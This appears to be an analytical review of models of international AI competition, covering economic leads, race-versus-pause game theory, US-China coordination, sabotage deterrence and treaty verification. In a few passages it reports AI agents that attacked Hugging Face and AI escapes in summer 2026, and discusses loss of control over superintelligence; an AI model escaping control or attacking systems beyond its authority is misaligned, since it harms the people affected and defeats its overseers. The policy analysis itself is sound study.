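The two speeds of investment are the model's closest equivalent to national institutions. With fast capital, developed financial markets direct money to wherever AI has raised productivity, and factories and equipment follow almost at once. Slow capital represents economies with cautious investors, capital controls or firms that struggle to borrow. Capital in these economies builds up gradually from savings.

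Suppose the technology and deployment gaps add up to 1. With fast capital, the leader's income is immediately 2.7 times the follower's. With slow capital, it is at first only twice as high, because the leader has not yet built the factories needed to make full use of its AI. If capital depreciates at 10 percent a year, half of the missing effect appears after about ten years.

Slow investment therefore delays a large gap much more than it prevents one. With a 12-month head start, 57 percent of fast-capital runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 46 percent of slow-capital runs, but the lead faded in about 20 percent of both. Each row of the table covers only 500 runs, so differences of two or three points may be chance. The mathematics also supports this conclusion, because when hardware is plentiful, the condition for a growing lead doesn't depend on the speed of investment.

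The model cannot compare one country's institutions with another's. Both economies in a run have the same kind of capital market, so the model cannot pair quick American investors with cautious European pension funds. The American advantage in raising money might matter much more than these results suggest. The model represents regulation and the quality of a country's organisations mainly through the head start, which fades within a few years at most, whereas real institutions often last for generations.

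### Slowing the leader down

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do. In the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, he went back to the point where the leader was five times richer and introduced one of two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and new data centres. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and rules on government purchasing.

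| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-accelerating progress | Hundredfold gap avoided, no self-acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

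Strong denial nearly always worked when the lead came from accumulated hardware and income, and rarely worked when AI was speeding up its own progress. This contrast partly reflects how powerful the policies could be in the simulation. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50. Where λx was above 0.06, AI progress kept accelerating itself whatever the follower did. A policy that cut off most of the leader's chips might have a much larger effect on its research.

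He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That seems right for self-accelerating progress, where strong denial avoided a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of runs if the follower acted early. It is less clear for the other runs, where strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and switching from weak to strong denial at the fivefold gap tripled the success rate.

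Full-stack denial resembles American export controls on China, but here the poorer country has to impose it on the richer one. Few followers have a chokepoint like ASML that would let them do so. Since the model measures only the gaps between countries, a policy that makes the leader poorer scores the same as one that makes the follower richer, although the second is better for the world.

### One parameter decides most runs

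Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5 percent of runs. A positive λx makes the right-hand side of both conditions negative or zero, and the lead then grows however weak the other effects are. His choice of range therefore settled the direction of those runs before he simulated anything. The lead faded in more than half of the remaining runs, which had no self-acceleration.

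About 78 percent of runs with self-accelerating progress reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5.5 percent of the other runs. A reader who gives self-acceleration a 10 percent chance and accepts the rest of the model should expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time instead of 51 percent. Sytsma says his results aren't forecasts, and he is right, because the shares mainly reflect how he chose values within the range.

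His reasoning for the upper limit is also questionable. He assumes that only the leader automates AI research and that this makes software progress four times as fast. He then counts half of software progress towards technology and supposes that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. This gives about 0.53 a year, which he rounds down to 0.50. But a constant increase in speed adds the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year, whereas λx makes the gap grow in proportion to its own size. Starting from a lead of 1.65 times, adding 0.50 a year for ten years gives a lead of about 245 times. Using 0.50 as λx gives a lead of 10³² times from that term alone, which is absurd for any real economy. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

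### Whether leads last

The debate over λx predates the model. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one view that once AI systems do AI research, the pace of progress depends only on how good they are at it. On this view, any gap can then only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

This overlooks the difference between a lead in capability and a lead in time. Sytsma cites *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which argued that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved gradually. Kokotajlo later withdrew a key part of that argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He compared two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, the lead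 in time shrinks because everyone's progress speeds up together.

If the leader's economy grew tenfold every year, a follower two years behind on the same path would be a hundred times poorer, but it would still reach the leader's present income in two years. Such a gap would not prove that the follower could never catch up by economic means. It could still be very dangerous while it lasted, since the leader might use it to stop the follower.

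How fast technology spreads is the harder question. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) finds that a leading country could pull away if growth kept accelerating, but probably only if it worked hard to stop others from copying its technology. Otherwise, for instance, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German factories, and the new machines would then be built in Germany. A country with 25 percent of the world economy also could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. Sytsma's simulation has only two economies, so it does not include trade among other countries.

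A commenter on the forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks would fall sharply once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. But a rival could still steal the AI's parameters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current security cannot stop a determined state from doing so, and that followers can also distil the leader's models.

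The record so far suggests that copying helps followers catch up, although it comes from a period when people still did most AI research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lag in months, the better measure, has not shrunk nearly as much. In a later framework, in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), Sytsma himself finds that a capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it. This helps a follower reach last year's frontier, but the leader may have moved on by then.

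*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explicitly models a follower copying from the leader. Copying closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. It contributes less as the gap closes, so a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

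The two models use different scales, but Gan's rate of copying is roughly four times the fastest that Sytsma allows. If Sytsma's range were extended to include Gan's rate, only about 28 percent of draws would be positive. Neither measured the rate for AI. Gan fitted his to a scenario, and Sytsma based his on how quickly ordinary research becomes obsolete. A better estimate of this rate would do more to settle whether followers can catch up than thousands more simulations.

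### No accidents in the model

The model provides no evidence about safety, because Sytsma assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend, that nobody misuses them and that people remain in control. In the model, a country that spent a year testing its systems would lose that year and gain nothing, because there are no accidents to prevent.

This overstates the disadvantages of caution. Jackson (2026) does account for the harm from accidents in competition between countries in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, and concludes that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive one. If a failure shut down a leader's power grid for months, for example, a slower rival with better safeguards might overtake it. In Sytsma's model, the follower can benefit only if the gap closes through copying, investment or policy.

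## Models of when rivals race and when they slow down

Sytsma left accidents out of his simulation, but other researchers have built models in which haste can cause a disaster that ruins every competitor. They use game theory to work out when rivals will race (develop at full speed) and when they will pace (hold capability near the level that safety work can support). In most of these models, a high enough risk gives rivals a selfish reason to slow down. Rivals may still race if they can't see what the others are doing or expect them to race anyway.

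### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

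A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. The extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* equal teams. The gain and the danger balance at

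*safety = μ / (n × enmity)*

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ at 1.5.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams, enmity 1 | Risk with three teams, enmity 1 | Risk with two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 50% | 0% |
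| Their own capability | 50% | 62.5% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 63% | 30% |

Information about capability raises the risk because teams learn when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety when a rival is close behind. However, at an enmity of 0.5, sharing everyone's capability is slightly safer than letting each team know only its own. And when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

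Each team in this model chooses its level of safety once, so it can't respond to what it later learns about a rival. The finding about information therefore may not apply to laboratories that watch each other for years.

### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability always grows faster than the threshold.

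There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits forever. The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur, and it may rise as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. Until a disaster, a firm earns

*profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)*

Here α is greater than β, so both firms earn more if both advance equally. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

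Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the value of each strategy to a firm, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is

*both pace forever = 1 / (r − g(α − β))*

*both race forever = 1 / (r − (α − β) + hazard)*

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

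With *r* = 0.25, *g* = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and yearly rates, profits grow by about 20 percent a year if both firms race and 10 percent if both pace. These numbers are only illustrative, since no firm grows that fast forever.

| Hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 6.67 | 3.33 | Pacing only |

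In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy. Pacing becomes an equilibrium, and worth as much as racing, when the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.10 here. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.20.

At a hazard of 0.05, racing for ten years has about a 39 percent chance of ending in disaster, but both firms still prefer to race. The model counts only the profits they would lose in a disaster, not the harm to everyone else.

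At 0.15, pacing is worth a third more than racing to both firms, but they may race anyway. The hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead, so if one firm will race regardless, the other cannot remove the danger by slowing down, and loses profit by falling behind. Racing is therefore the best response to racing. Pacing can also last if each firm expects the other to pace, but to race if it sees its rival stop pacing. The model does not determine which behavior the firms will expect from each other.

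Above 0.20, a firm with a small lead benefits from temporarily slowing to the speed of safety, even if its rival never slows. The rival closes some of the gap, but avoiding the risk is worth more to the firm than the lead it loses.

The two firms must also act before they get too far ahead of safety research. At a hazard of 0.15, firms that are level with each other and above the threshold would wait up to about 15 months for safety research to catch up. If it would take longer, they race, because the danger during the pause and the lost growth outweigh the benefit of eventual safety.

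### Hidden capabilities

Laboratories use new models internally before outsiders see them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can race undetected for the length of the lag. Its rival can then race too, but can't undo the lead the firm has built.

In the example, with a hazard of 0.15, pacing can be an equilibrium only if the lag is at most about four years. At a hazard of 0.11, the limit is about eight months. Pacing is still worth more to both firms at 0.11 (6.67, against 6.25 for racing), so hiding models for a year would lose them an arrangement they both prefer. Below 0.10, visibility doesn't help, because firms would rather race. At 0.20 or above, pacing can last at any lag.

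Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators track their internal progress. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in their model can't punish a rival for speeding up. Seeing each other's progress should help when rivals have time to respond, and may hurt near the end of a race, when they don't.

In this version of the model, hidden AI systems are harmless until a firm deploys them, but the AI systems that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. Secret racing is therefore more dangerous in practice than in the model, although a firm that recognises the danger to itself has slightly less reason to race in secret.

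### How much the prize matters

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much faster laboratories go when they compete. In the model, three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their compute to devote to capability research. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, while finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize.

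A month's delay allows more safety research. A competing laboratory accepts the delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

*hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's value and κ the effect of a head start on the odds of winning. With Gan's values (3, 0.25 percent, 0.5 and 0.075), the hurdle is about 8.3 percent. A rule that bound every laboratory would accept any delay that reduced the hazard by 0.25 percent, because delaying everyone equally leaves the odds of winning unchanged.

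| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, each counting the full hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Three, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
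| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that the three laboratories would use half their compute for research. If full-speed development has only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule still reduces that chance to about 4 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, however, no value of κ makes laboratories race as fast as he assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though for catastrophe in general and not for a race at full speed.

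A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule does. If it slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

Gan finds that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit how fast each company moves. Its audits might still make companies devote more compute to safety. If all three companies raised safety's share of their compute from 5 to 25 percent, they would respond to the lower danger by using the other 75 percent for capability research. The risk would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if they devoted the same share to safety under a common rule.

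Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But each laboratory in his model chooses its research share only once, so it cannot promise to go slowly for as long as the others do. Fudenberg and Koh show that such a promise can hold without any law if rivals can see each other's progress and the hazard is high enough. Gan's pessimism about pledges is therefore more convincing for secretive laboratories than for ones that let in outside evaluators.

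If the laboratories published everything at once, none could get ahead, so they would also slow to the common rule's pace. But foreign laboratories would also receive the findings, and Gan leaves them out of this calculation.

### When the players are countries

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China. Governments may care more than companies about being ahead, however. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a country this payoff:

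*security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability*

If ψ is positive, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The paper concludes that rivalry locks the world into a dangerous race. But the formula has no term for a disaster, and if ψ is 1, two countries that pause together lose nothing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a rival's progress hurts a country almost as much as its own progress helps, β is close to α, and the hazard at which pacing becomes an equilibrium falls almost to zero. The countries gain very little by advancing together, so almost any danger outweighs that gain. Yet racing remains an equilibrium up to the same hazard as before, 0.20 in the example. Fierce rivals would therefore have more reason to make an agreement, but each would still race if it expected the other to.

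Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model countries directly. Two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work, or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing has none. The cost of losing control is *C*, measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. A state will pause, provided its rival does, if

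*C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × rival's chance of winning − 1*

The rival's chance here is its chance if both pause. Roussel and colleagues call σ technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small advantage in speed nearly decides the race. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause can last if C is at least | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is at least |
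|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, equal states race if the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a problem of trust, since each would pause if it knew the other would. Above 8.9 times, self-interest alone is enough to make each state pause.

A clear lead creates another problem because it gives the follower a reason to race. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both states pause, it will pause whatever the cost of losing control. The follower is unlikely to win without cutting safety, so it will race unless that cost is at least 3.9.

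This is a good answer to the claim that a moratorium could never be in a state's interest, but the pause it describes is unusually attractive because one of the states still builds superintelligence afterward, with no risk and no downside to the delay. A real moratorium might last for decades without making the technology safe.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters, polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

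Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He studies a race already under way, in which the first country to deploy AGI dominates and the other gets roughly nothing. In a simplified version, a country that deploys first expects the prize minus the expected loss from ruin. If its rival deploys first, it expects the same loss and no prize. Because the expected loss is the same either way, even an enormous danger doesn't deter the country from racing to deploy first.

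The argument is valid if someone is certain to deploy soon and the risk is the same whoever deploys. It fails if waiting makes the rival wait too, or gives safety research time to reduce the danger. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down after the escapes of summer 2026, though only for weeks, and neither had to give up the lead permanently.

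### How long a pause between countries can last

A pause lasts only if each country can detect cheating in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, and 1 if the rival restarts in time. Cheating therefore stops being the better choice once inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as pausing.

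The difficulty grows during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. After two years, a follower that cheated would catch the leader in 5.7 months, down from 12 at the start. Inspectors then have to find cheating faster, which costs more. With Gan's assumed costs, the agreement is worth keeping until about month 19, or until month 32 if inspections cost half as much. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, the agreement could not start unless inspections cost less than Gan assumes.

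These dates depend on invented payoffs and the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable. In Gan's calculation, a leader overtaken during a three-year pause would still finish first. The claim that the time to respond is shrinking is better supported, since it follows from the growth of compute. That time would shrink more slowly under an agreement that also limited new chips.

A country that slows AI development alone can also make the world less safe if it slows at the wrong time. Gan tests a domestic rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe reaches a ceiling. Without foreign rivals, the rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With a less careful foreign follower racing, it raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 97 percent, because most of the delay comes near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch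 up. A rule that fixed research at 5 percent of compute and safety at 25 percent throughout would reduce the worldwide chance to 41 percent.

### What institutions could change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patient firms are more willing to pace if the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. With a constant hazard, as in the example above, patience doesn't change which equilibria exist. Investors or officials with longer horizons would therefore help only if the hazard grows. Roussel and colleagues point out that a president facing an election every four years may make short-term decisions that harm the country later.

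**The share of losses that developers bear.** In Gan's model, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent if each laboratory counted the full hazard it adds, even with the prize unchanged. Tan calculates that liability would have to equal twice each player's loss from ruin to stop premature deployment in a two-player race. No company could pay that after a catastrophe, so a government would have to act beforehand, for example by charging developers for risk or refusing permission.

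Governments can make laboratories' work more visible by requiring outside evaluators, training records and reports on internal models. This shortens how long a laboratory can race in secret. It is probably the least burdensome of these changes, but a government that treats its AI programme as a military secret will resist it.

If safety research advanced at 0.7 instead of 0.5 in the earlier example, racing would stop being an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.12 instead of 0.20. Pacing would then be the only equilibrium for firms facing a hazard of 0.15.

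Governments can change the number of competitors by merging projects or starting new ones. A joint frontier project by middle powers would add a competitor, which raises the risk in most versions of these models. The effect would probably be small while the project was far behind, since Armstrong and colleagues assume equal teams and the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the leader.

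### When governments disagree about the hazard

Most of these models assume that both sides agree about the danger. Suppose one government thinks the hazard is 0.05 and the other thinks it is 0.15, and the other numbers are the same as in the example. The less worried government values racing at 10 and pacing at 6.67, so it races. The more worried government can't remove the danger by slowing down, so it races too. Both sides will pace only if the less worried one finds it worthwhile, so evidence that convinces only the more worried side doesn't change the outcome.

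Disagreement about how bad losing control would be also undermines the case for a moratorium. In one example from the model by Roussel and colleagues, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal states hold different beliefs. One believes that losing control would be 10 times as bad as a safe win would be good, and the other believes it would be only as bad as a safe win would be good. The worried state pauses whatever happens, while the other races and wins about 82 percent of the time. The worried state's caution reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent.

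Tan's cancellation also fails if each country believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Each then expects that being first would reduce the danger, so a greater fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to race.

Fear of a race can weaken an agreement to pause, even when only one side feels it. A pause depends on the threat to resume racing if the other side cheats, but a government that believes a renewed race would very probably end in catastrophe may prefer to let the cheater win. Gan finds that when a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader's threat isn't credible for the first six months of a pause, and becomes credible only after safety research has made a race more survivable.

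Reducing the winner's advantage can get both states to pause even if they disagree about the danger. If the two equal states agreed to share more of the benefits, so that *W* fell from 1 to 0.7, the less worried state would pause as long as its rival did. One state could sign the agreement to avoid a catastrophe, and the other because winning was no longer worth the risk.

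## Coordination between the United States and China

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what either country builds. The Trump administration is determined to stay ahead. The best argument for this is that a large lead would make it safer to develop superintelligence, but critics answer that trying to develop it first is the greatest danger.

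### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lead in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

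In his view, a lead matters for safety because it gives the leader time to address risks. If American developers were two years ahead and had doubts about a system, they could stop for six months, or move much of their compute to safety research, and still finish first. With a two-month lead, they would have to keep going. A strong leader could also set terms for everyone else, as the United States did when it helped other countries with civilian nuclear power in exchange for rules against spreading nuclear weapons. He has little hope for treaties, because a government that fears superintelligence will also want it, and could break an agreement and win before anyone responded.

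The argument about time is reasonable, but it requires a larger lead than the United States has. A six-month delay would use up nearly all of its average lead of seven months. The lead is also hard to use for a delay because it belongs to several competing companies, and officials don't talk about using it that way. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

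Aschenbrenner also expected electricity to limit the largest projects more than chips would, which would favour China because it builds power stations quickly. So far, chips have limited China much more than electricity has. His warning that China could steal American algorithms or finished models has held up better, because the laboratories have since found many security flaws in their own systems.

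### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence, using the assumptions of those who favour it. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

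They see only three ways for the United States to escape this danger, and each undermines the case for racing. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to either. The United States might hide its project, but it could hardly conceal so much hardware, electricity and staff. Or China might expect to win and so see no reason to attack, but that would require a close race, which would leave no time to spare for safety.

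If the military assumption is true, loss of control is also more likely. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability. That would leave developers the least time to learn how to control the system. If they did control it, those few developers would have the same overwhelming power over their own country as over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy would survive an American victory.

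Racing to build superintelligence can be rational even when it risks loss of control. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent. Washington wouldn't have to trust Beijing, as long as inspectors could detect a Chinese project early enough to stop it.

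Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice between racing and holding back with a game. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. But a payoff of 2 makes winning alone almost worthless, and Aschenbrenner would put it much higher. If winning alone were worth 9, a country should hold back only if it saw at least a 50 percent chance that its rival would too. If it were worth more than 10, a country should race even if it knew that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore disagree with Aschenbrenner mostly about how good an American victory would be.

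### Would superintelligence win a war?

Both arguments assume that it would. Aschenbrenner thinks it could even disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and shooting down whatever it launched. He cites Iran's missile attack on Israel in 2024, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles. That rate isn't good enough against nuclear weapons. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and if it launched them all and 1 percent got through, six could each destroy a city.

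The attacker would also have to rely on a plan that nobody could rehearse. In 1991 the coalition's advantage against Iraq came from aircraft and guided bombs that were already built, and the F-117 stealth aircraft had first flown ten years earlier. Superintelligence might design better weapons in weeks, but building billions of drones would still require mines and factories, which rivals would notice. A cyberattack needs no factories, so it is the most plausible route to a sudden advantage. But a country that feared an attack on its nuclear command systems could isolate them further or build more warheads.

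Neither country seems likely to gain a decisive advantage within months, though one could after years of unhindered industrial growth. On that slower path, rivals would have time to copy or negotiate, and a desperate race or a surprise attack would make less sense.

However, governments act on what they believe. Frudd reports that Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's current term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. If Chinese generals agree, they may consider an attack whether or not he is right. Losing control of an AI system would also be dangerous even if he is wrong, since the system could do enormous harm without being able to defeat an army.

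### Sabotage as a deterrent

There are three main proposals for restraint, and they ask for very different amounts of cooperation.

| | Threatened sabotage | Negotiated slowdown | Narrow cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Any project that could give one country dominance | Large training runs, and perhaps some research | Accidents and particular military uses |
| How each side checks | Spying and satellites | Chip records, inspections and monitoring devices | Mostly by taking the other's word |
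| If someone cheats | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks | The others resume work or impose penalties | No agreed response |
| Main objection | A misjudgement could start a war | Hidden chips and better algorithms | The race goes on |

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country holds back from seeking dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to disable the project. Those rivals might start with covert tampering and go on to attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already roughly in this position, because data centres are so hard to protect. They want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres away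 from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage requires no treaty and very little trust. Katzke and Futerman predict the same attacks, but see them as a reason why racing is so dangerous. The threat prevents a race only if each government knows what would provoke an attack, and this is hard to define. A training run that produces a better chatbot may look the same from outside as one that leads to superintelligence. A rival that waits for proof may act too late, but if it attacks on suspicion, it may start a war over a commercial product. Sabotage would also delay a project for only a limited time if the engineers and their methods survived.

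Accidents make the threat more dangerous. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese data centre instead, the Chinese government might have spent those days believing that the United States had begun a sabotage campaign.

Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Sabotage does not reduce that risk if one project builds a superintelligence without its rivals noticing.

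### A negotiated slowdown

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues for a negotiated slowdown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows how detailed any such agreement would have to be. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

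The limit of 16 chips follows from the limit on training, though it looks far too strict. At 40 percent of capacity, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need about a month. The treaty can therefore safely exempt clusters as small as 16.

If a country cheated, the others could resume their own work or impose sanctions, and might eventually turn to sabotage. The agreement's effectiveness therefore depends on how much warning they get. Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest here, because a country that broke the agreement with a large stock of chips might finish before its rivals restarted. Reducing the number of chips that either side could quickly divert would help more than harsher penalties, which a country expecting to win would ignore.

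A slowdown would also need a way to end. If safety research made no progress, each government would face growing pressure from its own companies to leave the agreement. The institute says the political will for its treaty doesn't yet exist.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

Large AI projects are hard to hide. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they left and track them to their owners. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, building permits and cooling equipment. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips use 200 megawatts, as much as a small city, but 1,000 chips use 2 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out in an industrial area.

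Seeing a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Laboratories train general-purpose models and then sell them to the public, so a superintelligence project probably wouldn't look as different from civilian AI as Katzke and Futerman expect. Inspectors would therefore need access to the computers.

In a verification method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors then rerun a few of the short stretches between copies and check that each one produces the next copy. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the stretches, rerunning 30 at random would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it. Both sides would have to trust the computer that did the checking, because the copies contain the developer's most valuable secrets.

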